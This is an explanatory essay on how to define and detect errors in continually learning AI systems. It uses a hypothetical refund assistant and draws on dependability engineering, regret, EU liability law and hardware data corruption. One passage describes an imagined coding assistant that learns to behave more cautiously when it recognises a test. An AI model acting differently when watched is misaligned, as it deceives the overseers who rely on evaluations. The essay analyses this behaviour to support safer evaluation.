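# Defining and detecting errors in continually learning AI systems whose code and weights change

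## What changes in a continually learning system?

Continual learning makes lasting changes to an AI system while people are using it. Most AI models on sale don't change between releases. In a continually learning system, some new experiences lead to lasting changes, such as different weights, a new note in memory or rewritten code. Any such change is an *update*, and the complete state of the system between two updates is a *version*. People looking for errors in these systems have the usual difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong, and a test of one version may also reveal little about the next.

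The running example is a hypothetical refund assistant for a shop, described with round numbers. A language model reads customers' requests, looks up their orders, and either pays a refund or passes the request to a clerk. The assistant handles 100,000 requests a day. Every night the shop updates it from the day's experience, so each version is used for one day.

### Weights and a training step

A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the weights start out random and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its inputs. A reader can learn almost nothing from a single weight. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as examples, and says that even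 a specialist would struggle to work out from such numbers what a model was for.

The arithmetic of training is easier to follow with two weights than with billions. Suppose the refund assistant only computes a score, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the item arrived damaged and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is 1 if the customer bought it in a sale and 0 otherwise. If the score is above 2.5, the assistant pays a full refund immediately; if it is below 2.5, a clerk decides. Both weights start at 1. A damaged sale item then scores 2 and goes to a clerk, as the shop wants. A damaged full-price item scores 1 and also goes to a clerk, but the shop wants it to score 3 so that the customer gets a full refund immediately.

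So the shop trains on the damaged full-price item. A training step first measures how wrong the output is, usually with a single number, the *loss*. With the squared gap as the loss, that is $(1-3)^2 = 4$. The step then works out the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. For $w_1$ this is $2(1-3)\cdot 1 = -4$, and for $w_2$ it is 0, because the item was not in a sale and $w_2$ played no part in the score. Finally each weight moves a little way against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, $w_1$ goes from 1 to 1.4, $w_2$ stays put, and the loss falls to 2.56. In general

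$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the whole list of weights, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. After seven steps $w_1$ is about 2.58 and damaged full-price items get their refund immediately.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The damaged *sale* item's score is $w_1 + w_2$, which passes 2.5 on the second step. The assistant therefore starts wrongly paying out on sale items five steps before it gets the full-price items right, although no training example involved a sale. The model could represent both rules, since the weights 3 and −1 give exactly the scores the shop wants in both cases. Training on one case alone did not push the weights towards these values. Alternating between the two cases, with small enough steps, would have reached them.

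On a larger scale, this is called *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Transformer reports that researchers first saw it in tiny models more than 35 years ago, that it still happens in modern language models, and that some evidence suggests it is worse in larger ones.

It arises from a trade-off between *plasticity*, the readiness to learn something new, and *stability*, the retention of what the system could already do. A simple model of this trade-off is to minimise $L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{old}}(\theta)$, where $\lambda$ sets how heavily errors on old cases count. At $\lambda = 0$ the system learns with no penalty for forgetting, while a very large $\lambda$ makes it hard to teach. The two-weight assistant can satisfy both terms at once. Real systems often can't, and their operators seldom have a complete collection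 of old cases from which to compute the second term. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other embodied systems, therefore calls for measuring both the gain on new tasks and the retention of existing skills after an update.

A continually learning system can forget its developer's safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else and is not protected from later training. Not all forgetting is dangerous, though. An assistant that forgets French becomes less useful but perhaps no less safe.

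### What can change around the weights

A deployed model runs inside a larger system. Its *context* is the text it is currently processing, such as the customer's message, the order record and the conversation so far. Its *memory* is a store outside the model that it can write to and read back later. The *scaffold* is the ordinary program around the model, which calls it, gives it context and runs its *tools*, such as the function that sends the money.

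Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, classify systems by where experience accumulates. In a frozen system, it doesn't accumulate. In other systems, it accumulates in the context, which is lost when the session ends, in an external store that persists across sessions, or in the system's own parameters. They count all three as continual learning. But experience held only in the context leaves no lasting change, so it falls outside the narrower meaning used above.

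Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, offer a compact notation for everything that does last:

$$S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t).$$

$S_t$ is the state of the system after $t$ rounds of updating. $\theta_t$ holds the weights, and $A_t$ holds the memory, stored skills, tools and workflows that persist alongside them. $B_t$ is the computational substrate, the machinery that runs the rest and sets its limits. The refund assistant's scaffold code fits most naturally into $A_t$, and the servers and access permissions into $B_t$. Two versions with identical $\theta_t$ can still behave quite differently, for example if someone raises the payment tool's ceiling from €50 to €5,000.

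### One round of updating

An *updater* $U_t$ proposes changes and an *evaluator* $J_t$ guides the choice among them. A round starts from experience, $X_t$, which at the refund shop is the day's 100,000 requests together with the clerks' corrections. In the scheme of Gong and colleagues, the updater draws a set of candidate changes from this experience and the present state:

$$\mathcal{D}_t \sim Q_{U_t}(\,\cdot \mid X_t, S_t).$$

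$Q_{U_t}$ is a probability distribution, since the same day's experience could lead the updater to different proposals. Tonight's set might hold retrained weights, a memory note that a certain courier loses parcels, and a patch to the order-lookup code. The evaluator then runs its tests and picks one candidate:

$$\Delta_t^{\star} \sim \text{Select}_{J_t}(\mathcal{D}_t).$$

Last comes commitment. A function $F_S$ applies the chosen change to the old state, and in the morning customers meet the result:

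$$S_{t+1} = F_S(S_t, \Delta_t^{\star}).$$

As Gong and colleagues point out, the equations don't guarantee that $S_{t+1}$ is better than $S_t$. The new version is simply the one the evaluator selected. If the system can also rewrite its updater or evaluator, $U_t$ and $J_t$ need a version history as well, because the same candidate might pass one day and fail the next.

Updates differ in when they happen and how easily someone can find them afterwards. In *periodic retraining*, developers collect experience, train a copy away from customers, test it, and swap it in. *Physical AI* describes such a loop for robots, in which developers move from policy version $v_k$ to $v_{k+1}$ by finding a gap in ability, collecting data aimed at it, updating the policy offline, validating it, and releasing it only if it passes. The interval between versions can be a year, but *Improving Composer through real-time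 RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model with an interval of about five hours. *Online* updates change the weights of the model in use, without a separate copy. A refund request at 10:00 would change the weights used to answer the next customer at 10:01, and nobody could identify the version that gave a particular answer without a very detailed log.

Changes to memory or code can take effect just as quickly, but people can read them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes much of this difference: an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, whereas nobody knows how to cut a harmful pattern out of the weights reliably. (An operator who kept the old weights can of course put them back, at the price of everything learned since.)

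Two results from November 2026 suggest that editing weights directly is at least possible. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In a separate preprint, a model with 27 billion weights edited its own without training, and its best edit raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models in the same study made no edit or broke themselves. Both results are maths scores, and neither involves a bad habit that a model picked up from its users, which is the case the Oxford authors worry about.

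### Why an evaluation goes out of date

Developers usually train a large language model, freeze its weights so that they stop changing, evaluate it, and then deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that most safety testing depends on the freezing step. A test result is evidence about the weights that were tested, and it carries over to customers only because they get the same weights. Once the system learns in deployment, its weights no longer match the tested ones, and each update moves it a little further from the system described in the test report.

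The Initiative describes how an imaginary coding assistant could change without any attacker being involved. The assistant picks up knowledge of software exploits from security researchers who have honest reasons to discuss them. It also learns that users who push back against a refusal are mostly legitimate, so it refuses less. It may also come to recognise the style of a test and behave more cautiously in tests than elsewhere.

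The argument that an evaluation becomes less valid as the system changes seems right, but it doesn't establish how quickly this happens. The post compares an evaluation's validity to something with a half-life but doesn't measure one, and the rate must depend on what each update does. Small updates aren't necessarily safe, since the two-weight assistant started failing an old case after two small changes to one weight.

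Periodic updates also make the problem less severe. The refund assistant doesn't change between morning and night, so the shop can test each version before it opens. But the shop can't rely on slow tests. If a thorough evaluation takes three days and the shop keeps updating the assistant meanwhile, the assistant will have handled 300,000 requests by the time the evaluation ends, 200,000 of them with versions that the testers never examined.

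The sources disagree on whether to include memory. The Oxford post excludes it as mere lookup, since the weights stay fixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues include it because they are concerned with behaviour. Current practice assumes that a system gives the same distribution of answers to the same input, whoever asks and whenever, and memory breaks that assumption even when the weights don't change. If the refund assistant kept notes on each customer, two people could send identical requests on the same afternoon and get different decisions. Pacchiardi and colleagues' view seems more useful for finding errors, but it also makes the task harder. It is feasible to retest one shared version every night but not, as they concede, to retest after every change to every customer's notes.

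### How common is continual weight updating?

Continual learning is still the exception among large language models. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that, contrary to popular belief, most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights as they answer. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, likewise describes language models as mostly static once deployed. Developers still release the leading models as numbered versions. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) covered Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and thezvi, in *AI #197*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. Models could still change between numbered releases, but none of these reports describes a frontier model that learns from its users as it serves them.

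Narrower products have gone further. One is the coding model with its five-hour cycle. Trajectory, a startup, retrains open-source models on feedback from its clients' applications; UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* lists Harvey and Rogo among the users. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes factory vision software from MVTec that adapts to changing production conditions.

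Research is moving the same way. On 27 October Google Research published a method with a scheduled "sleep" phase, in which a model stops taking input and moves recent information into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats the method as a design that has not shipped but might. Memory features are already widely used, so much of the lasting change in today's assistants probably happens in $A_t$, with $\theta_t$ unchanged between releases.

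### Fault, error and failure

People use "error" in everyday speech for the cause of a problem, the damage inside the system and the bad result. Engineers distinguish the three, and the refund assistant example shows why. It is harder to decide what should count as an error in a system that is supposed to change.

A *failure* is behaviour that departs from the service the system should deliver. To recognise one, the shop needs a *specification*, a statement of what the assistant must and must not do. Suppose one rule in it is that damaged sale items go to a clerk. The two-weight assistant then fails if it pays such a claim in full by itself. The *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to the failure, here the pair of weights 2.58 and 1, which gives a damaged sale item a score of 3.58. The *fault* is the cause of the error, here a night's training data that included damaged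 full-price items but no sale items.

Days or months can separate the three. If the shop's next sale is ninety days away and no later update corrects the weights, the assistant will handle nine million requests without a failure of this kind. During that time the fault is *latent*, meaning present but without visible effect. The first request involving a damaged sale item is the *trigger* that turns the fault into a failure.

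Each also needs its own repair. Deleting the bad training data doesn't fix weights that were already trained on it. Restoring yesterday's weights removes the error, but it will be back by morning if the same data goes into the next night's training. The shop still has to decide what to do about the refunds it has already paid.

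## What counts as an error when change is intended?

The terms fault, error and failure come from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies when people can justifiably trust a computer system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines them as a chain. A system's *function* is what its makers intend it to do, and its *service* is its behaviour as users perceive it. A failure occurs when the service stops matching the function, and the fault behind it is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error.

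The word "adjudged" means that people can choose which cause to call the fault. In the refund shop, it could be the night's unbalanced data, the program that selected the data, or an engineer's decision not to keep old sale claims. In practice, people tend to trace the causes back until they find one they can repair.

Many errors never lead to a failure. If a later update happens to lower the assistant's second weight before the next sale, no customer will notice anything. Avižienis and colleagues call an undetected error *latent*, and a fault *dormant* until it produces an error. (A "latent fault", in the sense of any fault that has not yet caused a failure, is a broader idea than either.)

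The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 puts error before fault. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the standard's definitions: an error is an erroneous state or a human action that produces an incorrect result, a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, and a failure is the inability to perform a required function within specified limits. By these definitions, the shop's poor choice of training data is the error and the resulting weights are the fault, whereas in the 2004 usage the data are the fault and the weights are the error. Two engineers who agree about what happened to the assistant could therefore use the two words in opposite ways in their incident reports. The 2004 order suits learning systems better because it has a separate word for the damaged state between the bad data and the bad refund.

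Avižienis and colleagues count every modification during use as maintenance, and maintenance as a form of development. So each nightly update to the refund assistant is development, and can introduce new development faults. They distinguish maintenance from *fault tolerance*, a system's ability to avoid failures despite its faults, because maintenance involves an external agent such as a repairman. This distinction is less clear when a system writes its own updates.

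### Wrong behaviour without a wrong part

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's intended function rather than its written specification. A service can meet the whole specification and still be unacceptable, in which case the specification has a fault. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise a failure only from its consequences. Engineers can often correct the specification for conventional software, but a language model may never have had a complete one. The shop uses a language model partly because nobody can write rules for reading every complaint.

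The error is also hard to locate. Even in the two-weight assistant, it is in the combination of weights rather than in either one. Damaged full-price items need the first weight to be 2.58, and the second weight's value of 1 did no harm before. Lowering the second weight to −1 would fix the errors on sale items without changing the first. With billions of weights, there are far more combinations and far more possible repairs.

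An integrity check such as a checksum, a short code computed from a file to reveal accidental changes, can confirm that the weights are exactly those that training produced, but not that they are good. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an agent's memory, where a stored item can be intact and still wrong.

Wang and colleagues also applied the fault–error–failure chain to 95 failed runs of systems built from several language-model agents, looking for the earliest departure that led to each failure. Human labellers had already marked the "decisive" step in 88 of these runs, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. In 37 of the 88, the earliest departure came before the decisive step. A language model identified the departures, so the exact count may be off. Still, investigators will often locate the error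 at a different step depending on whether they look for the earliest departure or the decisive step.

A neural network can misbehave even when the code that builds it has no bugs, because someone set a training parameter badly or used an unrepresentative training set. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova et al., 2020) covers such faults, drawing on 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow and interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. The interviews revealed 27 types of fault that were missing from the public records, so a bug tracker probably gives a poor picture of what goes wrong in training.

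Humbatova and colleagues define a deep-learning fault as one where the network's behaviour is inadequate for its task and the root cause is a human mistake during development or training. The second condition is hard to apply to continual learning. The night's data at the refund shop accurately recorded a day without a sale. Perhaps an engineer made a mistake by not foreseeing the next sale, which Avižienis and colleagues would call an *omission* fault, the absence of an action that someone should have taken. But if nobody could have foreseen the problem, the definition of Humbatova and colleagues no longer applies, even though the assistant is just as wrong.

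### One update to judge

The assistant's makers want it to change, so new behaviour isn't necessarily an error. They could compare that behaviour with at least five things, and whether a single update caused an error can depend on which one they choose.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 past requests with an answer key that records whether the assistant should have paid at once or called a clerk. The old version gets 900 right and the new one gets 930.

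| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 880 | 20 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 50 |

Accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. The *regression rate*, the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, is 20/1,000, or 2%. The two are linked by a simple identity:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{fix rate} - \text{regression rate} = 5\% - 2\% = 3\%.$$

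The accuracy figure alone is therefore a poor measure of what broke. The new version could have gained the same 3 points by fixing 30 cases and breaking none, or by fixing all 100 of the old mistakes and breaking 70 other cases. If the 1,000 cases are typical of the shop's 100,000 daily requests, the new version will get about 2,000 decisions a day wrong that the old version got right. This estimate is rough because of sampling error, with a 95% confidence interval for the regression rate of about 1.3% to 3.1%.

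### Written rules

One option is to call any breach of a written rule an error, whichever version commits it. A rule that every version must obey in every case is an *invariant*. If $f_t(x)$ is the decision of version $t$ on request $x$, and $\varphi$ is true when a decision obeys the rule, the invariant is

$$\varphi(x, f_t(x)) = \text{true} \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } t.$$

Wang and colleagues specify an agent's task by the outcome it should reach, the invariants it must preserve, the actions it may take and its resource budget. An agent can therefore fail even when its final answer is correct, for example by disclosing private data without authorisation.

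At the shop, three of the 20 newly broken cases are damaged sale items that the assistant paid for by itself, against the written rule. Eight of the 50 fixed cases had been breaches of the same rule. There are no others, so breaches fall from eight to three. Both versions fail an invariant, which allows no breaches, but only the new version would pass a rule that allowed up to five in 1,000 cases. Both kinds of rule are useful. Avižienis and colleagues describe dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, and for some failures the acceptable number is zero.

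The other 17 broken cases breach no written rule, so a shop that checks only for rule breaches misses them. Sensible behaviour can also breach a rule. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a dangerous toy that the shop sold in a sale. Everyone wants customers with damaged toys to get their money at once, but each payment still counts as a failure under the rule.

### The previous version

Comparing with the previous version counts all 20 broken cases as errors, with or without a rule, but not the 50 that both versions get wrong, since the update didn't make them worse. The comparison also needs the answer key, because without it the shop can see that 70 decisions changed but can't tell the fixes from the breakages.

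Each night's comparison with the previous version misses errors that version already had. If tonight's update breaks a case and tomorrow's leaves it broken, tomorrow's comparison shows no regression. The shop can avoid this by keeping an older, carefully checked version and comparing every new one with that as well.

Counting regressions also treats all 20 cases alike. Sending an honest customer to a clerk adds one to the count, and so does paying a fraudster €5,000. Avižienis and colleagues instead rank failures by their consequences, from minor ones, whose harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic ones, whose harm is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit.

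### The developer's intention

The shop could instead judge each case by what it wanted the update to do. Five of the 20 broken cases are valid first claims from new customers, which the assistant now sends to a clerk. The shop asked for this change to reduce fraud but forgot to update the answer key. By that standard, only the other 15 cases are errors.

This comparison can also reveal failures that break no written rule. If the shop wanted quicker handling of honest claims and the assistant learned to approve any claim with a photograph attached, the shop can recognise that as wrong even if it had no rule against it. But intentions are vague about cases nobody imagined, and people can revise them afterwards to fit whatever happened. A deliberate trade-off can also be a fault. Avižienis and colleagues have a category for harmful decisions made on purpose but without malice, and note that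 people often recognise them as faults only after a failure.

Khlaaf has a more basic objection, that a system can harm people by doing exactly what its developer wants. If a shop wanted its assistant to wear customers down until they dropped valid claims, an assistant that did this well would make no errors by the standard of intention. She argues that safety engineers should look for ways the intention itself could harm others, as well as harm from failure to carry it out. That seems right, so intention can't be the only standard.

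### The best policy in hindsight

Learning theorists often measure a learner by its *regret*, the extra loss it suffered compared with some better policy that is known only afterwards. Let $\ell_t(S)$ be the loss that version $S$ would suffer on day $t$, and let $S_t$ be the version actually in use. *Static regret* compares the learner with the best single version for the whole period:

$$R_T^{\text{static}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(S_t) - \min_{S}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(S).$$

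*Dynamic regret* allows the comparison to use a different best version each day:

$$R_T^{\text{dynamic}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(S_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{S}\ell_t(S).$$

The two are equal for a single day. Suppose the best version the shop could have built gets 60 of the 1,000 cases wrong. The old version gets 100 wrong, so its regret is 40. The update fixes 50 of those cases and breaks 20 others, so the new version gets 70 wrong and its regret is 10. The update looks good when loss is the number of errors. But if loss is measured in money, and each fixed case saves €10 of a clerk's time while each broken case costs €40, the update saves €500 and costs €800, a net loss of €300.

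Static and dynamic regret differ when the right answer changes. Say the shop gets ten claims a day for damaged sale items. For the first 50 days they should go to a clerk, and then a new law requires immediate refunds for the next 50. Any fixed rule gets 500 claims wrong. An assistant that keeps sending them to a clerk also gets 500 wrong, so its static regret is zero even though it is outdated, and its dynamic regret is 500. An assistant that switches to refunds one day late makes ten mistakes, for a static regret of −490 and a dynamic regret of 10.

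Dynamic regret can be unfair in the other direction. If the right rule changed at random every morning, no learner could do better than guess, yet its dynamic regret would keep growing. Guarantees about dynamic regret therefore have to assume some limit on how much the world changes. Regret of either kind is also hard to calculate for a real shop, which seldom finds out whether a claim it refused was honest. And because regret is a total, it can be low even if the system performed very badly for an afternoon.

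### A permitted envelope of change

The last option is to limit how far behaviour may move, and to treat anything beyond the limit as an error until someone has examined it. One measure of distance is the share of requests on which two versions decide differently:

$$d(S, S') = \Pr_{x}\left[f_S(x) \neq f_{S'}(x)\right].$$

The shop might require $d(S_{t+1}, S_t) \le 5\%$ for each update and $d(S_t, S_0) \le 10\%$ from a version $S_0$ that it has audited. The update changes 70 of 1,000 decisions, or 7%, so it exceeds the 5% nightly limit. The advantage is that the shop can run this comparison on all of yesterday's requests without an answer key.

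A limit on the share of decisions an update can change counts improvements and regressions equally. An update that broke 20 of 1,000 cases and fixed none would change only 2% of decisions and would pass. Total change also needs a limit, because one hundred updates that each change 1% of decisions could together change every decision without any one of them exceeding the per-update limit.

Comparing a system's decisions before and after an update is a better way to measure how much it changed than comparing its weights. The two-weight assistant began to mishandle sale items after only two small weight updates. But a developer can reorder the units in a network, along with their connections, and change many weights substantially without changing any output.

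An envelope of change restricts what a system may become, whereas Khlaaf's *operational design domain* describes the operating conditions developers designed the system for, and so restricts where people use it. Some acceptance rules for medical and high-risk AI use an idea similar to the envelope. For the shop, the envelope works better as an alarm than as a definition of error. The shop would do better to keep invariants for the few things that must never happen and count regressions, weighted by cost, for everything else.

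### Stale models and useful forgetting

An assistant can also get worse when nobody changes it. *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, as when a new law alters which claims qualify for an immediate refund. Failures can increase even if only the mix of requests changes. If the shop holds a sale, the right answer to a claim about a damaged sale item stays the same, but the assistant receives more of these claims, so an old error in handling them produces more failures.

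To separate a bad update from a stale model, the shop can test both versions on today's cases. Write $a(S, t)$ for the accuracy of version $S$ on the cases of period $t$. Then

$$a(S_1, 1) - a(S_0, 0) = \underbrace{a(S_1, 1) - a(S_0, 1)}_{\text{effect of the update}} + \underbrace{a(S_0, 1) - a(S_0, 0)}_{\text{effect of the world}}.$$

Suppose the old version scored 90% last month and would score 85% today, while the new version scores 88% today. Changes in the world lowered the old version's accuracy by 5 points, and the update recovered 3 of them. A manager who sees accuracy fall from 90% to 88% may blame the update and restore the old version, which would lower accuracy by another 3 points.

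A stale model can still involve a fault if someone should have updated it and didn't. The code around a model can become outdated in a similar way. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 faults in 40 agent projects and traced 21.9% of them to *dependency drift*, in which external software that a project relies on changes and the project is no longer compatible with it.

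By the same reasoning, forgetting is an error if the system has lost something that its present function still requires. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, the assistant should stop applying the 30-day rule to new purchases. But customers who bought something the day before the change may still have 30 days, so an assistant that drops the old rule immediately could give them wrong answers for about a month. A test of retention should therefore use today's correct answers, including those for old purchases, rather than simply reward the new version for agreeing with the old one.

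Rarely used abilities are easy to misjudge in this way. If no customer has written in French for three months, forgetting French looks harmless. Whether it is depends on whether French-speaking customers are still part of the shop's business, which we can't tell from recent traffic.

### What is "one" error?

If the assistant wrongly pays for 100 damaged sale items because of one bad combination of weights, there are 100 failures but one error. *Handling adversarial errors* (paulfchristiano, 2016) raises the same counting problem for learners. Learning theorists can often prove a limit on the total number of mistakes a learner will make. They count mistakes by their effect on the feedback the learner receives, so a bad decision that brings no bad feedback doesn't count.

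Suppose people check a randomly chosen 1% of decisions. On average, "one" mistake then means 99 bad decisions that nobody checks, followed by one that somebody corrects. In general, if the learner needs $m$ corrections and a fraction $p$ of decisions get feedback, the expected number of bad decisions is

$$\frac{m}{p}.$$

A guarantee of at most ten mistakes thus allows about 1,000 bad decisions. If developers train a system for a month and then freeze it, it may repeat a mistake indefinitely because it never receives the correction.

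The shop's nightly schedule adds a little to the total. With ten wrongly paid claims a day and a 1% check, the chance of finding at least one on a given day is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. The shop therefore waits about ten and a half days on average and pays about 105 claims wrongly, even if one correction is enough. These figures assume random checks. If the shop relies on complaints, it may wait much longer, because customers rarely report money they weren't due.

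Random checks can also be a very slow way to find a mistake, as Christiano shows with an AI that must say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. The overseer asks the same question about each half of the range, rewards the AI if its answers are consistent, then picks one half at random and repeats the process until a single number is left, which a person checks by hand. If the AI's only false belief is that 1 is prime, its answers are all consistent but its overall answer is wrong. The check reaches the number 1 only about once in 8,000 attempts. Christiano concludes that overseers need a way to direct their attention to the cases most likely to be surprising.

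He also stresses that these guarantees limit the number of mistakes but not their timing. Those mistakes may come at the worst moment, so he would rather have systems that can survive a few badly timed errors than rely on errors coming at a harmless time.

### A legal standard for products that keep learning

Courts in the European Union will have to decide when a learning product is defective. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the product liability rules of 1985, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider all the circumstances, including how a product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after release affects it.

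Learning is therefore not a defect in itself. The standard is the safety people may expect, which the developer's intention and written specification don't settle. Under Article 7, a product also isn't defective solely because a better one, or a better update, exists. The old refund assistant, with 900 correct answers, would not be defective just because the new version has 930.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products generally stay under the 1985 rules, although the law firm Jones Day's commentary, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new ones. Where product safety law sets no threshold for a *substantial modification*, the Directive applies a two-part test. The change must alter the product's original performance,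 purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. This test is close to an envelope of permitted change, with the risk assessment as its boundary.

Most of the refund assistant's failures would fall outside the Directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. A customer wrongly refused a refund has suffered none of these and would need another legal basis for a claim, such as the contract with the shop. The shop couldn't claim for its own losses under the Directive either, because only natural persons have a right to compensation.

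A household cleaning robot might learn overnight to move faster and then break someone's vase. Ordinarily, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product's release. The Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, such as software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still send updates has this control, so it can be liable for either a bad update or an outdated model. It may still have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect at any time while it kept control, but member states may restrict that defence.

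The person with the broken vase will still find it hard to prove their case. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, written before the Directive, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) listed continuous learning among four features of AI that make it hard to prove what caused the damage. They used cleaning robots as one of three case studies, and argued that an expert could struggle even with full access to the documentation, training data and logs. The Directive partly addresses this difficulty. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it fails to do so. They must also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but that will be hard if it updates its robots every night and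 hasn't kept the version that was running when the vase broke.

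## Can a bad update be corrected like a corrupted message?

A bad update mostly can't be corrected like a corrupted message. Mobile phones, hard disks and space probes use *error-correcting codes*, which add spare information to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some of it arrives wrong. A code restores what was originally written, but a computer usually stores a bad update exactly as training wrote it, so the code has nothing to repair. The shop therefore can't rely on this method to let its assistant learn freely every night and remove the errors in the morning.

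### Three copies and a vote

The simplest code sends every bit three times. The sender transmits 1 as 111, and if the receiver gets 101, it takes the majority and reads 1. Suppose each copy flips with probability $p$, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two copies flip, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

For $p = 0.01$ this is 0.000298, so sending three copies instead of one cuts the error rate by a factor of about 34.

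The *decoder*, the circuit or program that makes the repair, doesn't need the original message. It can compare the first copy with the second, and the second with the third. If only the first comparison fails, the first copy differs from the other two. If only the second fails, the third copy differs, and if both fail, the second copy differs. Practical codes use many overlapping comparisons of this kind and need far fewer spare bits. But the comparisons only test whether the copies agree, so if two copies flip, the decoder overwrites the correct one.

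The figure of 0.0003 depends on four assumptions, all of which a learned update can break. They are that a correct message existed before the noise, that the designer knows roughly what the noise does (here, flip one bit in a hundred), that the copies fail independently, and that the noise doesn't reach the decoder.

Usually there is no correct message to recover. Training gave the two-weight assistant the weights 2.58 and 1. The shop can store three copies of those numbers and recover them perfectly after a disk fault, but the assistant will still pay for damaged sale items by itself. Nobody ever stored the weights it should have had, such as 3 and −1. The shop can return to yesterday's weights, which engineers call a *rollback*. This does correct errors against a fixed reference, but it removes the night's good changes along with the bad ones.

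Bad updates also differ from the noise that codes are designed to correct. Codes work because valid messages are far apart. For example, 000 and 111 differ in three places, so one flip leaves a message closer to the original than to any other valid one. Good and bad weights have no such gap. The two-weight assistant handled sale items correctly when its first weight was 1.4 and wrongly when it was 1.72. The shop also can't look for the few weights that changed, because training changes most of them by design. And engineers can't reliably estimate the probability of a night without sale items, or of fraudsters choosing their claims to mislead the assistant.

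Independence fails if the shop trains three copies on the same night's data, because all three will learn to pay for sale items.

In a memory chip, the decoder is a small fixed circuit that the stored data can't alter. But the evaluator that judges an update may be a model that learned from the same customers, or a program that the system can rewrite. Even in hardware, a fault in the part that does the checking can cause any checksum scheme to raise false alarms, according to *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026).

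### Damage to stored weights and to arithmetic

Once a version has been accepted, error-correcting codes can protect its weights as they would any other message. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) describe the limits of this protection in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. The most common error-correcting memory repairs any single flipped bit in a piece of stored data and detects any two. Three or more flips can go undetected, and the memory doesn't protect data while a processor is computing with it or sending it over an unprotected connection.

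*Silent data corruption* occurs when a hardware fault produces a wrong result without warning. If a processor multiplies two numbers wrongly during a training step, the computer saves the wrong weight and computes a checksum for it, so the checksum protects the wrong value.

Such faults are rare on any one chip but routine in a large cluster. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about 1,000 processors per million in Google's fleet passed testing despite defects that cause silent corruption. According to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google repeated about 0.25% of the training steps for its Gemini 2.5 models because their figures looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats, or about one in 6,700 of all steps, involved real hardware corruption.

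A defective chip can behave much like a model with a rare trigger. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year afterwards. Some processors passed general stress tests but failed on particular training data. When engineers replayed the workload that had first revealed the fault, one processor could fail every time and another only once in 100 million replays. In ByteDance's experience, standard industry synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective devices.

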